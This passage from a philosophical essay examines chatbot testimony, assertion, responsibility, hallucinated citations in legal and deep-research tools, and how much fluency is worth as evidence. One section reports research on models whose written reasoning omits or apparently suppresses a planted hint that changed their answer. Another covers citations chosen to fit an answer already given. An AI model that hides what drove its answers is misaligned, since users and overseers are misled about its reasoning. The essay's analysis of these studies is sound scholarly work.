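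The assurance view also has a weakness. A guarantee from someone who is usually wrong gives little reason to believe what they say. And a man who overhears the assistant telling a customer when the shop closes learns the closing time too, although she guaranteed nothing to him. The guarantee seems to explain why the customer can complain if the doors are locked at five better than how either listener came to know the closing time.

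### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey's best-known example is a creationist teacher whose job requires her to teach evolution. She does so accurately, and her pupils come to know that human beings evolved from earlier species. The teacher doesn't know this herself, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that testimony can give listeners knowledge the speaker lacks, and that whether it does depends on the reliability of the speaker's statements rather than her beliefs.

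This view strengthens the case that chatbots can give testimony, because whether a model has beliefs does not matter. If the model's statements about capitals are reliable, a user can learn from them as the pupils learn from the teacher. Its statements about undocumented birthdays are not reliable, so nobody can learn the surveyor's birthday from them, even when the date is right.

The teacher's lesson also came from good sources, textbooks by people who did know that humans evolved. Suppose she has lost a page of her notes and makes up the year a particular fossil was found. Even if the year is correct, her pupils don't come to know it. A chatbot can likewise move from a well-documented fact to an invented one without changing its tone.

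Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals, and does not extend it to machines, according to Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). The philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why she excludes machines if a testifier need not believe what they say. A testifier need not intend to inform the hearer either, since Lackey accepts that eavesdroppers can gain knowledge from testimony.

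Sanford Goldberg argues that a hearer's justification can depend partly on how well the speaker formed her view, because we can assess a person as a thinker. A thermometer cannot think well or badly, so when someone relies on it, her justification is only as good as her own grounds for doing so. Wheeler replies with the example of a trader who buys a stolen diamond from a burglar. The burglar is guilty of theft and the trader of dealing in stolen goods, and neither's guilt passes to the other. But this comparison may support Goldberg more than Wheeler. Even an innocent buyer does not usually come to own a stolen diamond, so what she gets from the sale depends on what the seller did.

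### What assertion requires

A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use this example when they set out the conditions philosophers place on assertion. Speakers must understand their words and be able to have beliefs and intentions. On Paul Grice's influential account, they must also intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe partly because she recognises it.

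Many current models can't reliably reason about what people think, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Williams and Bayne. But Grice's conditions may also be too demanding for people. Someone who calls "Bus is coming!" to a crowd at a stop has probably not formed three nested intentions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion separates descriptive accounts of this kind from normative ones, which hold that rules govern assertion. Philosophers disagree about the main rule. The table applies four candidate rules to the two answers about Australia's capital and the surveyor, whose birthday the model happened to get right.

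| Rule | "Canberra" | "3 March" |
|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you know | Kept, if models can know things | Broken |
| Assert only what you believe | Kept, if models can believe things | Broken |
| Assert only what you are justified in believing | Kept, if reliability is enough for justification | Broken |
| Assert only what is true | Kept | Kept, by luck |

Breaking a rule is different from not being subject to it. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule, but a cat that knocks the rook over doesn't, because it isn't playing. Liars break most of the rules of assertion and still make assertions. Hallucinations therefore show at most that models would often be bad at making assertions, not that they don't make them.

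The difficult question is whether the rules apply to models at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining fails the first, and that models tuned for correctness may meet it but still fail the second.

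Williams and Bayne explain that sanction in this sense has three conditions: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People keep track of how accurate a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgement. To show why the last condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it or that it was asserting the temperature.

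The example is persuasive, although Butlin and Viebahn do not say exactly what makes something bad for a system. They suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. Their account can still allow that a hermit with no interest in his reputation makes an assertion when he warns a hiker that the path is flooded. Losing credibility could be bad for him whether he minds or not, since he may one day need someone to believe that he is ill. It is hard to think of anything similar for a chatbot. Its developer may retrain it or lose customers, but the lost sales are bad for the company.

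### Edge cases, quasi-testimony and make-believe

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots can give testimony leaves too much unexplained. People worry about false statements in a chatbot's answer to a factual question but not in its story about a dragon, which suggests that the chatbot presents only some of its output as fact. Chatbots also do much of what people expect from someone who has made a claim. They defend their claims, give reasons for them, mostly avoid contradicting them, and take them back when shown to be wrong.

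Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers. A small child whose parent asks what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She only partly understands what she is saying, has a limited grasp of other minds and does not worry about her credibility. Yet her answer resembles her older brother's statement that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call answers like hers proto-assertions and place chatbots' outputs in the same broad category, though chatbots and toddlers have different strengths. On this view, most of the objections show that chatbots have the features of assertion only in part.

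Other philosophers, including Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, reply that nobody can half-promise or half-assert. The comparison with children makes this hard to accept, because there is no obvious day when a child makes her first full assertion. But the toddler is reporting a real visit to the zoo, whereas the model has nothing to report about the surveyor's birthday. If chatbots are proto-asserters, they are proto-asserters in both cases, so the category does not help a reader decide which answer to believe.

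Freiman and Miller use a different intermediate category, quasi-testimony. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if its designers built it to produce language in a way that resembles testimony closely enough, and if the output conforms to a norm like the one for human testimony in the same setting. Their standard example is an automated airport announcement. Some philosophers had also required that the machine be capable of insincerity. Machines can meet this requirement in a way, since the designers of a call centre's system may have chosen the number in "You are third in line" to stop callers from hanging up. But Freiman and Miller see no reason to exclude an honest airport announcement.

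"Conforms" is ambiguous here, but it is more natural to require only that the norm apply to the output, not that the output satisfy it. Otherwise a chatbot would give quasi-testimony when it says "Canberra" but not when it invents a birthday, which would be strange because false human testimony is still testimony. The account is also dated. Freiman and Miller distinguished machine speech from human speech partly because machines followed scripts, could not easily change the subject and did not joke. They added that the notion would need rethinking if this changed, as it since has.

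Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output means nothing, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate and does not follow the conventions of a language. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts this and calls the output "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Users play a game of make-believe in which a character answers them. Such games can teach people about the real world. For example, someone who is told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is.

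On this account, users need not be confused. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, which he took as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and that she may have asked him to leave only because she did not want a colleague to watch.

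Mallory applies the same make-believe account to pocket calculators, and Williams and Bayne object that chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance. The account also doesn't explain why the answer "Canberra" is safe to use outside the game and the surveyor's birthday isn't, since the character gives both answers equally well within it. Mallory leaves this question to the study of particular systems, so the account doesn't settle which answers to believe.

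These positions may not all compete. In a talk abstract (ArgLab, *Neri Marsili on "Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI"*), Marsili proposes that machine utterances meet different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel that models assert in one sense but not in another.

### Treating a model as if it testified

In a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much. One proposed definition of "AI-testimony" requires that no human be directly involved in producing the output. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it as her own. Her professor realises that a chatbot wrote it but learns something from it about Soviet media. A theory of learning from chatbots should seemingly cover this case, but the definition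 may exclude it because the student chose the essay.

Bell proposes instead reasoning about a system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists reason about one thing by studying a model of another. The method assumes that the properties behind the conclusion are similar in the system and the human, and that no known difference between them breaks the connection. For example, someone choosing between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field would ask the same questions as they would about two rival experts, such as how often each has been right, what biases each has and whether other experts agree. Bell grants that models have no intentions or sincerity, but does not think this matters to the choice.

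The method needs care when a user checks whether systems agree. Agreement among several experts is good evidence when they reached their conclusion independently, but Copilot and Gemini agreed about bixonimania because both repeated the same hoax. Bell lists training data as a feature that people lack, but doesn't treat it as an obstacle here. The comparison can still hold, since human experts can also rely on one bad source, as the paper in *Cureus* showed. A user should therefore ask whether the systems are independent as well as whether they agree.

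### Who answers for a false output?

If a model can't be held responsible for what it writes, perhaps someone else can. Williams and Bayne report Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Nickel holds that the ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

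It is hard to say that the developer vouches for a model's sentence, because no one at the company chose it and usually no one there has seen it. Goldberg makes a similar point about instruments. When a father takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but not for the reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller reply that people do not always vouch for the content of what they pass on either. In their example, a constable on patrol asks how his wife Betty is. A paperboy, a woman on a balcony and a neighbour relay the question to her, and then relay her answer, "I'm fine", back to him. Each of them vouches only for passing the message on correctly.

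But that chain ends with Betty, who vouches for the claim that she is fine. A chatbot's answer about Canberra traces back to the many people who wrote that Canberra is the capital, whereas no one made the claim it gives about the surveyor's birthday.

A developer can still be responsible for how reliable its product is and for what it tells customers about that reliability. An organisation that uses a chatbot to speak to the public takes on more responsibility. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the system issues. Similarly, if a museum's chatbot says that the museum is open on Mondays, a family who arrive and find it closed can complain to the museum, because it invited them to rely on the answer.

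According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn object to calling even such a system a proxy that asserts things. A spokesman who only reads out a statement asserts nothing himself, while one who chooses his own words makes claims about what his employer thinks and can be blamed if he gets it wrong. A chatbot is not reading out a statement, and it would be like the second spokesman only if it could already make assertions. The objection affects how to describe the museum's chatbot, but the family can complain to the museum either way.

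Others can also hold a user responsible for a model's text if she presents it as her own claim. The lawyer who submitted ChatGPT's invented cases, for example, had vouched for them to the court. A commenter on the LessWrong post *llm generated text is not testimony* holds that text from a model is not the testimony of the person who shares it. That is true in the sense that the text need not reflect anything she thinks or has seen.

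That leaves the ordinary case of someone asking a general chatbot a question at home. The developer vouches at most for the product's overall record, no museum is involved, and the user has not repeated the answer to anyone. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't be held to account for the value of their outputs, and that their "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is plausible as a claim about taking someone's word, but too strong as a claim about justification in general, since a tree's rings can justify a belief about its age and nobody accepts responsibility for them.

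### Reading an instrument

Ernest Sosa treats testimony as a kind of instrument. On his view, people learn from speakers and fuel gauges because both reliably indicate the truth. Most drivers don't know how a fuel gauge works, and they don't need to know in order to learn from it. If he is right, users can learn from a chatbot even if it doesn't assert anything.

Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so if knowledge from testimony required testimony to be generally reliable, we would have none. But Sosa could look instead at how reliable a particular speaker is on a particular subject. Their stronger point is that an instrument isn't reliable just because someone has built it. Even atomic clocks drift, so laboratories average several clocks and recalibrate those that stray. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings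 in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had to work out which to trust. Chatbots have behaved similarly so far. They agree about Canberra, but ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three different meanings for PGGB.

Another worry is that nobody wrote the chatbot's sentences. Fricker calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks passengers can rely on them because they relay what is known. Somebody at the airport or the airline knows when the flight leaves, whereas a chatbot can state something that no one knows to be true.

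This objection to the instrument view is not decisive, because nobody wrote a calculator's answer to 48,391 × 7,206 either. People trust the answer because the calculator uses one procedure that works for every multiplication it can display. A chatbot has no comparable procedure for every question. It answers some kinds of question reliably and invents plausible answers to others, so a user can rely on it only if she knows which kind she is asking. The instrument view therefore holds for kinds of question on which someone has tested the model, such as capitals, even if nobody has tested the exact sentence, but it gives a user no reason to believe what the model says about the surveyor's birthday.

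Chatbots are also harder to interpret than gauges. ChatGPT described John Major's fall into a pond because Fisher's prompt assumed that he had fallen into one, whereas a thermometer does not show a higher temperature because a worried parent expects a fever. A parent who doubts a thermometer has to find another one, but a user who doubts a chatbot can ask it for its sources and reasons, which will be written by the same loop that wrote the answer.

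## Do the sources and reasons a model gives justify its answer?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. The chatbot answers "1927", which is correct, and cites a journal article that does not exist. Newspapers and parliamentary records from that year provide good evidence for the date, and the chatbot probably learned it from text based on such records. But the user has seen none of this evidence. If she believes the date because of the cited article, her belief is not based on any of the good reasons for it.

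### Having a reason and believing for that reason

A woman reads both the weather forecast and her horoscope, and both predict rain. The forecast gives her a good reason to expect rain. But if she ignores the forecast and expects rain because of her horoscope, her belief is no more reasonable than if she had never seen the forecast. Philosophers say she has justification to believe it will rain, but not a justified belief.

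She lacks the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Most philosophers think that a justified belief requires this relation, though Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* challenges that view.

Philosophers disagree about what makes something the reason for a belief. On the causal view, which *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* calls standard, a reason has to help cause the belief. But causing a belief isn't enough to make something a reason for it. Suppose a weather forecast startles a woman into dropping a mirror, and she takes the broken mirror as a sign of rain. The forecast has caused her belief, but it isn't her reason for it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several alternatives. On one, a belief rests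 on a reason if the person is disposed to give up or revise the belief when she loses the reason. On another, the reason must seem to her to be a good one. On a third, it depends on what she would say if asked to defend the belief.

That last account doesn't suit chatbots well. The chatbot, if asked to defend "1927", may well name the invented article, which can't have produced the answer. The causal and dispositional accounts are more useful because they suggest changing the supposed reason to see whether the answer changes. Even someone who thinks models have no beliefs can run this experiment.

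*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. It points to cases where a model acts correctly but explains its action wrongly, and to others where it diagnoses a problem correctly but fails to fix it. A wrong explanation is decent evidence that the explanation did not guide the action, but the action may still have had a good basis, just as a cyclist can steer well with a mistaken theory of how bicycles stay up. The failed repairs are even weaker evidence of improper basing, because a mechanic may have excellent reasons for her diagnosis and still botch the job.

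### How retrieval works and where it fails

Many chatbots now look for sources before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents, by matching words or by comparing lists of numbers that represent meaning. It selects the passages that seem closest and adds them to the prompt. The language model then generates an answer from the question and the passages, usually with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to giving a student an open-book exam.

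*Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* reports tests of three commercial tools, with examples of several ways that answering from retrieved documents can fail. One is that the search finds the wrong passage. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The search had probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

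The search can also find a relevant passage that does not support the sentence it is cited for. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court decided. In another answer, it credited a court with recognising users' rights to what they made in the online world Second Life, when the court was only describing what the company had announced.

Finally, the model can add something that no retrieved passage contains. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may also follow its training data over the retrieved text, for example when a passage describes an exception to a rule that the training data states many times. A model with search therefore still has to judge its own knowledge. As Yona and colleagues point out, it has to decide when to search and how much weight to give results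 that conflict with what it has stored.

Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 questions in advance, so that they could not pick the ones that produced errors, and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The 1927 answer would count under this rule, and so would an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support.

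| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents, whether or not those documents supported the answers.

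Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, which made the rule harder to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the claims in place. If so, it removed the sources readers needed to check the statements most likely to be false.

### Working links and unsupported claims

The tools have changed a great deal since 2024, and newer studies cover general chatbots and "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write long reports. The simplest check is whether the links they give work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 5% to 18% of links did not work, depending on the model. It classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages,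 had no copy of it. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented.

They call these rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented. The rates may therefore be too high for some models.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate of invented links, and it supplied 113 links per question on average. But more links don't always mean a higher share of invented ones. OpenAI's deep research system supplied 41 per question and invented only 3.5% of them.

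Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% figure. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

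A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then retrieved the cited pages and used a language model to compare them with the claims. The table gives their results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
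|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A glance at the linked page will therefore usually reassure a reader, although for some of these models the page does not support the claim in about half of cases.

The last column measures whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, although Onweller and colleagues call it factual accuracy. A true claim can be missing from the cited page, as in the same-sex marriage example. The method may also exaggerate the problem, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the source may not have been meant to cover. It also counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, checked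 50 to 100 of the judging model's decisions by hand while setting it up.

When models were allowed to search more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools at most twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, but with a limit of 150 uses this fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts from different sources when they have too many. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test that explanation separately.

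Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where deep research systems lose the support for their claims. These systems divide the work among several "agents", each a language model with its own task. Some search, others take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone. For each sentence an agent wrote, the researchers checked whether the agent's input supported it and whether the agent had passed on the right citations.

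Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 4% of short extracts from single documents were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries of all the results of a search. The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on notes that cited none.

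By these figures, about 59% of the errors in the final reports (0.85 × 0.69) were claims that the orchestrator had grounds for but failed to cite properly. Unlike in the case of the invented article, the system had a reason for the claim and used it, but the reader can't see that reason. The estimate is rough, since Hirsch and colleagues tested only 20 research questions, and their automatic method agreed exactly with human judges on 76% of the sentences they compared.

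### Citations chosen to fit the answer

Even if the link works and the page says that parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, the model may have answered from memory and then found a page that agreed.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. This applies the causal view of basing to citations. In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and answers "Berlin". One document in the prompt states that Berlin is the capital and another praises its nightlife. If the model already had the answer and only matched it to a document containing the word, it might cite either. If it cites the first, the output doesn't show whether that document affected the answer.

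Researchers asked Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, a set of real user questions and noted short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", for which it had cited a source. They then added each phrase to the end of another document and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if that document had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

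Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their experiment doesn't support that figure. It measures how often the model cited doctored documents, not how many of its ordinary citations are to documents that played no part in the answer. The experiment does show that a few matching words can be enough for this model to cite a document. Wallat and colleagues assume that adding a document doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, but they acknowledge that it might.

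Some systems don't need such a test. They write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so the sources can't have produced it.

### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Models also offer arguments for their answers. Hila describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists and had a separate component for justifying their conclusions to users. Such a program could list the rules it had applied. A language model has no such list, so it explains an answer by generating more text.

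Reasoning models write their reasoning before the answer. Their earlier text becomes part of their input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, as it presumably did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK and counted the Ds correctly. But something in the prompt may also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the reasoning a model gives acknowledges what influenced its answer. Twelve open-weight models each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young took the hint to have influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in these 10,276 cases and judged that it acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

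| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was right | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

So in about three cases in ten, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

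The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's other method, which began by looking for telltale phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%, probably because models often mention the professor without admitting that they are following him. An earlier study found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%, and Young partly attributes the difference to more explicit hints.

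Most users see the final answer rather than the reasoning. By counting keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. But a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, so the hint may have been dropped along with the rest.

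*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the standard used in such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find an argument for it, and that argument might then produce the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating all reasoning that omits the hint as fabricated. In Young's experiment, though, the hinted option was always wrong, so any argument the model found for it was flawed.

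A more direct test is to change the reasoning. Young describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Answers changed considerably more on some tasks than on others. The models therefore seem to base only some of their answers on the reasoning they write.

People also give reasons they did not act on. Suppose a manager hires a candidate who went to her old school. She sincerely says that she chose him for his experience. His experience was a good reason to hire him, but it may not have been her reason. She can't find out by thinking harder, because she may never have been conscious of preferring someone from her old school.

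It would be unfair, then, to demand complete reasons from a model when no person gives them. But the comparison is grounds for being more careful with the manager's reasons, not for trusting the model's more. Models are also easier to test, because researchers can remove the hint and ask again. They can't have the manager decide again with the candidate's school changed and no memory of the first decision.

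### Support that a reader can check

The user who received the invented article might instead have received a working link to the Australian parliament's own account of its history. If she opens it and reads that parliament moved in 1927, she now believes the date because of that page. Her justification depends on the basing relation between her belief and the page, which holds even if the model guessed the date and added the link afterwards. Similarly, a reader can learn an answer from page 40 of a book even if the friend who suggested that page picked it at random.

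A machine-checked proof is an even clearer case. A program called a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the model found the proof by luck after a thousand failures. The user has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement matches what she meant to ask, but she doesn't have to trust the model.

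A supporting page is weaker than a proof, partly because other pages may contradict it, so how the model found the page can still matter. If the model settled on its answer first and then looked for agreement, it could probably have found a page for many false answers too. For example, some web pages described bixonimania, an invented disease. A page found in an even-handed search is therefore better evidence than the same page picked because it agreed, but the reader can't tell from the link alone how the model found it.

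Written reasoning can support an answer even if it didn't produce it, as long as the reader can check the reasoning. If a model works out 48,391 × 7,206 step by step, for example, the reader can check each step. But if a model recommends one of two drugs and writes that it weighed their side effects against the patient's history, without setting out the comparison, the reader has nothing to check. The statement then supports the recommendation only if it truthfully reports what produced it, and Young's results are a reason not to assume that. If the model actually followed a doctor's opinion mentioned in the prompt, it will probably follow the next doctor's opinion too, including when that doctor is wrong.

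An unopened link gives a reader reason to believe a claim only to the extent that the system's links are usually reliable. Few people will open 113 links, but checking a few at random is informative. If only half of a report's citations supported their claims, the chance that five randomly chosen ones would all do so is about 3%. A reader who finds that all five support their claims therefore has fairly good evidence that most of the others do too, while two failures would give her reason to doubt any claim in the report that she hasn't checked.

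## When is a person justified in believing what a model says?

According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees rely on language models' output without verifying it. They may still have good reasons to believe it, since people also check very little of what they learn from newspapers or colleagues. But because they don't check the output, those reasons have to come from how it reads or from what they know about the model.

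### Fluency as evidence

A dinner guest talks easily about bankruptcy law, uses technical terms correctly and answers questions without hesitating. The other guests reasonably assume she knows the subject. People usually pick up the vocabulary of a field through the same long study that teaches them the facts, so someone who lacks the facts tends to reveal it when she talks.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this evidence is worth:

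odds of being right, given fluency = odds beforehand × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the guest sounds fluent in 80% of her correct answers and 20% of her wrong ones. The ratio is 4, so a listener who started at even odds should now think her four times as likely to be right as wrong. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and all 100 sound fluent, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 70 to 30. A reader who finds one of its answers more believable because it is well written has made a mistake, even if the answer is true.

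A chatbot's fluency is evidence about its training. If it writes good Basque, its training data presumably contained a lot of Basque. But once a reader knows this, another fluent sentence in Basque gives her no further reason to believe what it states.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same ratio to scientific results. Genuine results nearly always look convincing, so the value of looking convincing as evidence depends mainly on how often false results look convincing too. They cite a study in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written abstracts for genuine ones. If the reviewers accepted 90% of the real abstracts, the ratio would be about 2.8, which is weak evidence. Better writing by newer models would bring the ratio closer to 1.

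Detail can mislead a reader in the same way. A legal citation with two parties, a court, a volume and a page seems too specific to be an invention. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the evidence that people imagine in such cases "phantom evidence" and measure it as

Δ = log₁₀(N / k)

where N is the number of possibilities the observer has in mind, and 1/k is the probability that a convincing output would appear even if what it claims were false. In their illustration, N is a million and k is 50. The observer thinks that there was one chance in a million of a false result looking this good, when the chance was really one in 50. She overestimates the evidence by a factor of 20,000, so Δ is about 4.3. For a chatbot that produces a well-formed citation whenever someone asks for one, k is close to 1 and the detail is worth nothing.

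A convincing output is weaker evidence when it was chosen as the best of several. If a false claim has a 1 in 50 chance of looking convincing on each attempt (k = 50), the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts looks convincing is 1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰, or about 33%. If a genuine result looks convincing nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to about 3. Polishing the text or asking the model to grade its own answer can't repair this, because neither adds new information about the world, as looking up the case does.

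### When a model sometimes declines

Suppose developers take the chatbot that got 70 out of 100 questions right and train it to abstain. It now declines to answer 7 of the questions it used to get right and 24 of the 30 it used to get wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Declines 31 questions selectively | 63 | 6 | 91% |
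| Declines 31 questions at random | about 48 | about 21 | 70% |

The selective model answers 90% of the questions it would get right and 20% of those it would get wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the fact that it answered, unlike its fluency, is decent evidence that the answer is right.

The example assumes that the model's decisions to answer or decline have an AUROC of 0.85. This is a fairly favorable assumption, since 0.85 is at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report for realistic factual questions.

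A reader who has seen a chatbot say "I don't know" a few times can't tell from this whether it is the selective model or the random one. A reliabilist can still consider her belief justified if it came from the selective model, since 91% of that model's answers are right whether or not she knows it. An internalist will want her to have a reason to think the model declines the right questions, such as published test results.

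### Which track record?

Even a well-tested accuracy figure may be the wrong one for a particular question. Suppose that 60 of the original 100 questions were about well-documented facts, and the chatbot got 58 of them right. The other 40 were about obscure facts, and it got 12 right. The overall figure of 70% describes neither group, since the chatbot got about 97% of the first group right and 30% of the second.

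This is the generality problem again, but a practical answer is for the reader to use the model's record on the narrowest kind of question that she can recognise and that someone has tested. If she asks about a minor medieval treaty and realises that little has been written about it, 30% is the better estimate. If she cannot tell which group her question belongs to, she has to use 70%, provided that her questions resemble those in the test. That figure is almost certainly too high or too low for her question, but she cannot tell which.

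A user's own experience with a chatbot will tend to make it seem more reliable than it is. People mostly notice whether an answer is right when they already know the subject or can easily look it up, and models do best on those subjects. She may remember fifty correct answers and no wrong ones, but all fifty were on subjects she knew or could easily check, and she now needs help with one she can't. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) similarly argues that errors in research are most likely to go unnoticed where existing knowledge is weakest, which is also where scientists most want help.

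A person can get some clues about whether to believe an answer from the question itself, since exact dates, page numbers and quotations about little-known people are risky. But any record of a model's accuracy applies to only one version, which its developer may replace within months.

### Trusting a process nobody can inspect

No reader can follow the billions of calculations behind a model's answer. Philosophers of science had already faced this problem with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know all those parts. If a belief were justified only when someone had followed every step behind it, nobody could be justified in believing the results of a climate simulation.

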